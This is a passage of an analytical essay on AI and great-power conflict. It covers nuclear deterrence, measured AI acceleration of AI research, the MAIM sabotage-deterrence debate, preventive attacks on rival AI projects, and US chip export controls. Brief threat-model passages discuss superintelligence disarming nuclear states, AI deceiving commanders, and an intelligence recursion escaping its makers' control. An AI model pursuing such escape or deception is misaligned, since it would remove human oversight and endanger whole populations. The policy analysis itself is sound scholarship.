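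Assuming independence favors the defender, because a cyberattack on its command system might disable all of its weapons at once. Fearon thinks a state can reduce this danger by isolating the system from outside networks and encrypting its radio links. The effect of such an attack would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or bring down the government before the system recovered.

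He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. A shield that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads would let ten through. Missiles that change course unpredictably are difficult to intercept. A state that lost confidence in its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or send them into ports on underwater drones.

Fearon expects AI to matter in conventional war. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could break into its rival's military networks while protecting its own might also gain a large but brief advantage. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because troops trying to take territory have to expose themselves.

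### Threats that are hard to imagine

Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it is supposed to be something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues, replying to doubts that people could lose control of AI, argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They take a similar view of nuclear forces, suggesting that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

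The comparison with gorillas is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Fearon's list of countermeasures, since gorillas would have prepared for the wrong attack, but it does not show how likely a disarming attack is. Fearon also has an answer that doesn't depend on imagining what superintelligence could do. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no opponent, however intelligent, can know the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information.

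Intelligence helps most with obstacles such as difficult design problems. It helps less with missing information, the time needed to build hardware, or the impossibility of realistic testing. Nuclear forces seem to rely heavily on these last three obstacles for protection, so Fearon has the stronger case for the near future. His case is weaker for new ways of controlling or deceiving the people who command those forces. He accepts that AI capable of highly effective mind control would be an exception, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the worst problem.

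Fearon also warns against assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy advanced AI work everywhere. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with them.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on how fast a power shift might come is how far AI already speeds up its own development.

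Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed ways to track how fast AI is advancing inside leading AI companies in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its records for July 2026. Claude studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By this estimate, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

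The rise is striking, even though Anthropic used its own model to do the rating. But AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster research becomes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before. If AI instead made that 26 per cent five times as fast and another 64 per cent 1.3 times as fast, research would be about 1.55 times as fast.

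Anthropic's judgement is consistent with a gain of this size. In August, the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The gain could rise quickly as AI takes on more of the work. If AI made 90 per cent of the work five times as fast, research would be about 3.6 times as fast, and the remaining 10 per cent of the work would take more than a third of the time.

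Much of the remaining work is deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of how Claude chooses the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

Google DeepMind's evidence supports a more cautious view. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind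 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI can help a great deal with parts of a project without making the whole much faster. The safety report is the better evidence on speed because it assessed the whole process.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of these claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A foreign government would know even less. Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that rivals are more likely to fight over a build-up they cannot see.

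### From better AI to greater power

Faster research does not increase a state's power until people put the results to use. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They still expect AI to improve quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. Fearon makes a similar point about armies. An AI system may produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people have to build the factories and officers have to work out how to fight with the drones. Each step requires many decisions by people who want different things.

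Others expect much faster change. In a 2023 survey, more than half of the AI researchers who took part saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues cite this survey and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's view that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely. These forecasts are about technology, while Kapoor and co-authors' objection is mainly about what happens after a technology exists. That objection is weakest for cyberattacks, which need few factories and people, so a sudden shift in power would probably begin with them.

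Researchers also disagree about whether speed is dangerous. In her chapter of the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps worries most about a long approach to AGI in which governments misjudge what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. In another chapter, Miles Brundage argues that racing leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. The bargaining model supports Kreps on openness but not on speed, since a fast shift can cause a war even when neither side hides anything.

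### How long a lead would last

The strongest public models on tests of ability in late 2026 are American. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone with enough chips can run it. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

Another common measure is the number of important models each country produces. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The count shows that China is a serious competitor, but it is a poor measure of how good China's best models are.

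How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. The Next Web reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The table shows, for two hypothetical lags, how many times longer the leader's tasks would be than its rival's.

| Time for task length to double | Rival six months behind | Rival one month behind |
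|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

An intelligence explosion could therefore turn a modest lead into an enormous one, even if the rival stayed the same amount of time behind. A rival that could copy the leader's work within a month would avoid most of this disadvantage.

Copying a model can be much quicker than developing one. A model's weights are computer files, so a spy who steals them gets the result of years of work. A developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of that model's ability. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Publishing a model's weights also gives them to foreign rivals. But the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so China has to steal those models,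 imitate them or develop its own.

A stolen model does not come with the chips to run it. If two states have the same model and one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies to do research or look for flaws in its rival's networks. Espionage may therefore give a state as good a model as its rival's but still leave it able to run fewer copies. This disadvantage may not be permanent, since better algorithms could, as Rendall and colleagues expect, eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

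A lead would become permanent if the leader used it to stop everyone else from catching up. If rivals stayed six months behind, the leader would have each new weapon to itself for about six months, assuming both sides took equally long to build it. That could be long enough to carry out an attack, but probably not to occupy a large country or transform an economy. The United States' atomic monopoly did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union.

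### Which windows could open

The state that is behind faces the most danger when its rival gains a fast and lasting lead that could allow the rival to defeat its nuclear forces. A temporary lead could instead tempt the leader to use its advantage before its rival catches up.

| The lead in AI | If it could defeat nuclear forces | If it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and lasting | A window of vulnerability approaches for the state behind, which has a short window of opportunity to stop it | The state behind loses bargaining leverage and may lose disputed territory, but is safe from conquest |
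| Fast but temporary | A window of opportunity for the leader and a window of vulnerability for the state behind, both closing when it catches up | A short window of opportunity for the leader to make limited gains |
| Slow and lasting | A window of vulnerability only if the state behind fails to strengthen its nuclear forces in time | A gradual decline that leaves time to bargain |
| Slow and temporary | Little chance of a window, because the state behind can catch up first | No significant window |

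With the United States ahead in AI, China would face a window of vulnerability and the United States would have a temporary opportunity. If China took the lead, their positions would reverse. The evidence from late 2026 best supports a temporary lead that could not defeat nuclear forces. AI is improving quickly, but the American lead is a matter of months, and nobody has shown that AI can disarm a nuclear power. The most likely windows therefore involve cyberattacks and disputed territory, and they could open for either country.

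Leaders may still act because they believe they face something worse, as Karl Mueller warns in the collection that includes Fearon's chapter. Patell and Guest point out that China might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten China's survival. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, they would put the overall danger at 12.5 per cent. That is a high risk for a government to accept when it thinks the country's survival is at stake.

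## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that great powers would fear a rival's superintelligence enough to sabotage it, and that this fear could keep the peace. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

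The idea of attacking data centres is older than MAIM. David Abecassis recalls in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Yudkowsky wanted the countries that signed to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. MAIM can start without an agreement because it relies on each state's fear for its own survival.

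### What MAIM threatens

The threatened attacks range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states start with the mildest, so that a rival could back down before the conflict grew. A state would act against a rival's project if it could upset the balance of power. Their main example of such a project is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people.

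Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these threats follow from the situation states are already in. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and no promise to use it peacefully would reassure them. An intelligence recursion might also escape its makers' control, which would endanger even their allies. They also argue that the leading projects are easy targets. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily, most developers have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

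The theory is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper mixes the two. In a reply below their article, a defender of the paper concedes that it could have been clearer. According to the reply, AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today, and states should try to keep them that way because mutual vulnerability is safer than an unchecked race.

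Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage preemptive, but in Levy's terms it is preventive, because the rival is not about to attack. In an early critique written at the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr describe the threat as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. Both sides in a real crisis could make these arguments sincerely, which is one reason to expect conflict.

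Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. Reaching the forbidden goal must require a state to cross a line that its rivals can monitor and have clearly explained. Those rivals must be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened action must harm the state more than crossing the line would benefit it, and the state's leaders must take both into account. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns whether these conditions hold.

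### Seeing the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government could follow a rival's progress well enough. Developers might spread their computing across many sites or conceal it, and a visible data centre does not reveal how dangerous the AI inside it is. Abecassis points out that even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that they can make a finished model much more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's programme reliable enough to justify starting a war.

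Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion this month. A state's spies would detect a real recursion nine times out of ten, but would also raise a false alarm one time in ten when there was none. If they raise the alarm, the chance that they are right is about 16 per cent (0.018 out of 0.116). The declining state in the earlier bargaining example was ready to attack on a 15 per cent suspicion, so it would act on the alarm and would be wrong about five times out of six.

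If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to one in a hundred, the chance that an alarm was correct would rise to about 65 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to inspect each other's data centres, and expect the threat of sabotage to give them a reason to agree. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to secure the inspections, but a state needs the inspections to know when to carry it out. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the hidden project, but that would be a much broader form of blackmail.

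The trigger is also hard to define. Wildeford and Delaney expect a developer to approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show, for example, that AI came to lead about a quarter of the company's research work within six months, but did none of it with full autonomy. A rival whose trigger was full autonomy would have had no reason to act during this rise, and could not have been sure how much warning it would get before that point.

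Abecassis thinks recursive AI self-improvement might produce a decisive advantage within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. They add that if those projections are wrong, inspections would let states choose an earlier trigger for attack. An earlier trigger leaves more time to respond but also covers more projects that would never have become dangerous.

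Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. This is a fair answer to the claim that vague threats can never work, but a vague threat protects a power grid more easily than it restrains AI development, because an attacker knows when it is causing a blackout, while an AI company may not know that it is about to frighten a foreign government.

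### Whether sabotage would stop the work

Cyberattacks are the least provocative way to interfere with a project, but they may do little lasting damage. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so Abecassis expects them to go back to an earlier copy if someone tampers with a later one. The Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian enrichment machines it could have reached. Chips in different places, run by different companies, would be even harder to disable all at once.

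Strikes on buildings would destroy more, but Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, replies on behalf of MAIM's supporters that the most advanced computing is still highly concentrated, so an attacker might need to destroy only a few sites. Moving the work to protected or scattered sites would take time and money, and a rival could use that time to catch up.

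The two sides partly describe different goals. An attacker that wants to prevent superintelligence for good would have to keep finding and destroying new projects. One that only wants to avoid falling far behind needs a delay long enough to catch up, which is much easier to achieve. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that stealing a model could serve the second goal, because it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

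If both states used sabotage, however, the gap in capability between them might stay the same. Suppose one is six months ahead and sabotage halves the speed of both. The state behind now needs a year to reach its rival's current level, and by then its rival will have advanced by the same amount. Both states would still have more time to negotiate or make AI safer.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than to nuclear retaliation. They made the comparison in September 2025, before the much larger war of 2026. That war makes the comparison less encouraging, because repeated attacks on a far weaker country left its enriched uranium unaccounted for and its programme harder to inspect.

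### Why a state might race anyway

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state threatened with sabotage may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails. Giving up its AI project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, because it loses the project either way.

An invented example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a mutual halt at 60, and having its project wrecked at 30. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing is worth 100(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or 100 − 70*q*. The government therefore prefers a mutual halt only if *q* is above about 57 per cent.

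If a state's rival would keep racing, stopping may be worth no more than 30 to that state. Racing is then the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. The threat of sabotage works much better when the state making it also credibly promises to restrain its own programme, so MAIM depends on both the threat and the promise.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. It could push that state towards slower and less risky methods, make it spend money on protection, and show its rivals how hostile it was. They describe deterrence as a route to agreements that states could verify and enforce. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when a state produces advanced chips or gathers large numbers of them in one place. Rivals could see these activities more easily, although the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

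### Keeping an attack from becoming a war

A cyberattack on an American AI project would risk war with a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance, which may never come, is a smaller danger than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite a nuclear threat to show that vague deterrence works. That threat could therefore also deter the attacks on which MAIM relies. A small cyberattack might not provoke retaliation, but it would probably not stop the project either. The more damage an attack does, the more likely the victim is to respond.

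Gradual escalation might solve part of this problem by giving both governments time to negotiate. Delaney adds that it could convince American leaders that China was serious, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. But gradual escalation also gives the target time to protect its data centres, copy its work and prepare a response. A government that expected this would have reason to start with a larger attack.

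MAD depends on knowing who launched an attack, and sabotage is often hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja say this matters less for MAIM, because the project is wrecked whoever did it. That is true of the damage, but an anonymous attacker cannot easily tell the victim what to stop doing, and the victim may blame the wrong country. If a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, sabotaged an American project, the United States might suspect China.

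Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A state that fears domination may attack on poor intelligence even if nobody has proposed a deterrence theory. This is a reply to critics who blame MAIM for creating the danger, but not to those who doubt that MAIM would reduce it. To answer the second group, Hendrycks and Khoja need to show that states would accept the inspections and agreed limits that are supposed to make the threats safer.

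### How likely an attack is

Delaney, who had earlier criticised MAIM with Wildeford, split the argument into three claims and estimated the probability of each. He thought it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

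Together, these estimates put the chance that MAIM would work as predicted at about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). They also imply a 42 per cent chance that China would carry out damaging attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that it would do so without making the United States back down, which is the most dangerous of these outcomes. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements. If each were ten points lower, the chance of MAIM working would fall to 15 per cent, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to 39 per cent.

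RAND's most detailed work on the question concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked what AGI would mean for international stability if rapid progress towards it continued, using three scenarios for how the pressure to act early might lead to war. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same conclusion.

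Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables behind the analysis:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

These are close to Levy's conditions for preventive war. They explain why the probability of an attack can be low even if AGI turns out to be very powerful. Leaders would have to expect a large shift in power, fear what the rival would do with its advantage, believe that an attack would prevent the shift, and expect to avoid a general war that could be just as disastrous. Doubt about any of these could be enough to make them wait.

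Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Delaney's 42 per cent is compatible with a low probability of war because he counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as military strikes. A state could do a good deal of damage through cyberattacks or sabotage without starting a war. In estimating whether leaders would act, he also assumes that they already fear American superintelligence, whereas Burdette and Demelash allow leaders' beliefs to vary.

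### Attacks to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash's least expected finding is that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Most discussion of MAIM is about China sabotaging an American project. The finding implies that if the United States developed AGI first, an American attack on China would be the greater danger.

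Applying their four variables to the two situations suggests why.

| What matters | Attacking to stop a rival's monopoly | Attacking to keep a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| The expected power shift | Leaders have to rely on forecasts of what AGI can do | Leaders have used AGI and can see what they would lose |
| Whether an attack would work | The attacker is behind in AI | AGI may help the attacker find targets and break into networks |
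| The cost | Possible nuclear retaliation, and a rival that may soon have AGI | Possible nuclear retaliation, though leaders may trust AGI to protect them |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Depends on how the leading state has behaved | Depends on what leaders expect the rival to do with AGI |

A state with a monopoly on AGI would be growing in absolute terms, but its power would decline relative to its rival's as soon as the rival began to catch up. Under Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, a militarily dominant state in relative decline is the most likely to start a major war. Its window of opportunity would close when the rival got AGI.

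The United States had a window of opportunity during its atomic monopoly but did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs and expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. AGI might remove the first restraint by making an attack look easier. It could also reduce the need for one, since a government that AGI was making richer and safer would have a lot to lose in a war. We cannot tell from one historical case which effect would be stronger.

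A short lead would also limit the opportunity to attack. If the rival was six months behind, the leading state would have six months to notice that its monopoly was ending, agree on a plan and carry it out. If the rival could copy the leading state's model in a month, the monopoly might end before the government had agreed on a plan.

### What leaders think AGI can do

A government could attack even if the window it perceives is not real. Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, the fear that a rival is about to overcome that deterrence could lead to an attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks a state with that fear might feel an "imperative to strike first".

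Uncertainty could lead a state to ignore a real window of vulnerability as easily as to imagine a false one. Wildeford and Delaney think a government would need to be very confident that AI was about to decide its fate before it risked a war. It might not reach that confidence until it was too late to act.

Sarah Kreps prefers a faster and more open race because of this uncertainty. She argues that the longer the "pre-AGI zone" lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge a rival and make a bad mistake. She also sees AGI as a kind of infrastructure for thinking that could help governments predict each other's behavior. Brundage, however, thinks the speed itself is dangerous.

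Which of them is right depends on how much a fast race would raise the danger in each year. Suppose a slow approach to AGI takes ten years, with a 5 per cent chance each year that a mistake leads to an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then about 40 per cent. A two-year race is safer only if its yearly chance stays below about 23 per cent. At 15 per cent a year, the total chance is 28 per cent, and at 25 per cent a year it is 44 per cent.

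This calculation leaves out what happens after AGI arrives. If a fast race gives one state a monopoly, the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely could still follow. Kreps's case is strongest if several states reach AGI at about the same time. It is also stronger if the race is open, but the editors of the collection question whether states in fierce competition would share more information.

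Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's study that telling leaders how powerful AI could become might help them prepare, but might also persuade them that they have to attack. Clark does not settle whether telling them is safer than staying silent. Silence is also risky, because a government that first takes the subject seriously during a crisis will have little time to check what it hears.

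### What American and Chinese officials have said

Many Americans already describe AI as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese analyst could read such statements as evidence that the United States wants more than a commercial lead, though they do not show that it plans to attack anyone.

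Some American analysts have discussed attacks openly. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He recommends that American policymakers run an exercise to work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins (2026) put the most alarming possibility, military strikes, in the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

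Stokes's report includes strikes on Chinese data centres before China has AGI, alongside diplomatic, espionage and cyber options, according to 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language news site in Canada. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless because it could start a war between nuclear powers over what the data centres might do later. The site's own commentary, which does not represent the Chinese government, says that competition in technology is no reason for war, but accepts that a think tank's report is not American policy.

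In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Iran was retaliating in a war already under way, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attack shows little about whether China or the United States would start a war over AI.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Both governments therefore treat AI as a matter for diplomacy as well as competition. It is less clear how worried Chinese leaders are about AGI.

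The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that China's leaders see artificial general intelligence (AGI) as attainable and necessary. The state builds computing centres, funds research and relies on companies to turn breakthroughs into products. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the final goal. But Alibaba sells AI and so has a commercial reason to make such claims, and a state can pay for computing centres without expecting superintelligence.

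Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that the country's AI researchers are not guided by it as those in Silicon Valley are, and might never be. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence.

China's armed forces have more immediate uses for AI. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told senators in April 2026 that he thinks the Chinese military values AI for finding targets and working out an opponent's intentions (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Paparo is an outside observer, but if he is right, Chinese officers already see AI as a source of military power. That is a much weaker belief than thinking AI could leave China defenceless.

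### China's option of following

China might also decide that it doesn't need to build the most advanced AI first. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a strategy, at one end of the range of possibilities, in which China uses AI widely and occasionally releases a large model to show progress. This could also encourage the United States to spend its effort on the most advanced models. The essay presents this strategy as a possibility, not as something China is known to be doing.

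Delaney reasons that an attack would be less attractive to China if it expected to copy or steal American models soon after they appeared, because it would not fear falling far behind. He sees two weaknesses in relying on this. China has fewer chips, so it might remain behind even with the same model. Influential people in China are also more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could be working on other methods when the breakthrough came.

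The danger of an attack could rise suddenly if a state could no longer copy its rival's models. Suppose American companies began protecting their models well enough to keep Chinese spies out, just as AI was taking over AI research. Chinese leaders who had counted on catching up might conclude that they had a few months left to act. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work.

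The United States may face the same choice. Stokes recommends preparing to copy or steal AGI if China develops it first, although he admits that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technical secrets. A state that thinks it can catch up this way has a less drastic way to respond to a rival's breakthrough than bombing the rival's AI programme.

### What policy games can show

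Nobody has yet faced the decision these theories describe, so some researchers use games in which people act as officials. Abecassis has watched people play two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development altogether.

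His experience supports the view that states might attack without starting a general war, and his doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival. But he saw a limited number of games, and the rules or the person running each game may have set the damage from each attack. If a game's designers assumed that sabotage only causes delays, its players could not learn whether it can do more.

RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on those that used a scenario named Two Moonshots. A person playing the national security adviser leads the participants through a crisis that threatens America's security or economy and could be a step towards a future transformed by AI. The participants work out what the crisis means for the United States.

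This exercise helps find gaps in American plans, but it is much less useful for estimating how often China would attack, because it is about what the United States should do. Players in such games also learn at the start that something important has happened in AI. Real leaders would first have to decide whether to believe it, and according to Burdette and Demelash, that belief matters a great deal. People may also take risks in a game that they would not take with their own country.

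### When the risk would rise

Rendall and colleagues expect several changes to make an attack more likely. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and people often misjudge what it can do, so two rival governments could each conclude that they were ahead. Both could also enter a crisis confident of winning if one had broken into the other's military networks without being detected.

They also worry about how states would respond to a fear of falling behind. A weaker state might let AI make some nuclear decisions so it could still respond to a fast attack. Even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to use force in a crisis. The risk would then come from a crisis over something other than AI, such as a clash at sea, in which each side thought it had little time.

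They think a state is more likely to attack once it can see a rival's intelligence explosion begin, which complicates the case for openness. Inspections would prevent attacks based on false alarms, but they could also give a frightened government the proof it needed to attack if the alarm was real. For openness to reduce the danger overall, a state that saw an intelligence explosion begin would need some way to stop it or share in its results without attacking.

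## Chip export controls and Taiwan

A government can also slow a rival's AI programme by refusing to sell it chips, as the United States has done to China since 2022. Export controls are much less likely than sabotage to start a war immediately. But if they work, they weaken China relative to the United States, so a policy meant to preserve the American lead could open a window for China.

### When trade restrains a state

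*Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* sets out the two main views in the long-running debate over whether trade prevents war. Liberals argue that trade makes war more expensive, while realists see dependence on trade as a weakness that a state may try to escape by seizing resources and markets. Under Copeland's trade expectations theory, a dependent state has good reason to keep the peace while it expects trade to continue, but may fight if it expects a cut-off to weaken it.

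In McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, Copeland illustrates dependence with two states that each produce 100 without trade. Trade raises one state's output to 110. If its partner then cuts it off, its output falls to 85, because it has specialised and must adjust. Copeland measures its dependence as 25, the full drop from 110 to 85.

A small extension of this example shows how expectations matter. Let *t* be the chance that trade continues if the state stays at peace, and *s* the chance that a war would secure the goods it needs. Let *n* be everything else the state expects to gain from the war, minus all the other costs of fighting. Peace is worth 85 + 25*t* and war is worth 85 + 25*s* + *n*, so the state prefers war when

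*n* > 25(*t* − *s*).

Dependence restrains the state when *t* is larger than *s*, and pushes it towards war when *s* is larger. The table shows the value *n* must exceed for the state to fight.

| What the state expects | Dependence of 25 | Dependence of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade is safe (*t* = 0.9, *s* = 0.1) | 20 | 4 |
| A cut-off is likely and war would not secure the goods (*t* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
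| A cut-off is likely and war would probably secure them (*t* = 0.2, *s* = 0.6) | −10 | −2 |

In the last row, a very dependent state would fight even if the war were otherwise a net loss of up to 10.

The political scientist Patrick Shea objects that a state can adapt to a trade cut-off and eventually regain its earlier output. Copeland replies that its rivals will keep growing in the meantime. If both states start with an output of 100 and the former partner grows to 120 during a five-year recovery, the recovered state will have 83 per cent of its rival's output. Copeland assumes that the state's leaders care about the future as much as the present.

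In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) reach a related conclusion by considering limits on how a state can invest its resources. They argue that a weaker state may prefer war even while it is rising. The risk is greater when few institutions restrain the stronger state and the weaker one has a small sphere of influence.

### American controls at the end of 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips. They also cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, so they restrict what factories in Taiwan can make for Chinese customers.

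President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), he allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. From 15 January 2026 the government considered such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that exporters had to certify, among other things, that the United States had enough supply. China still could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer.

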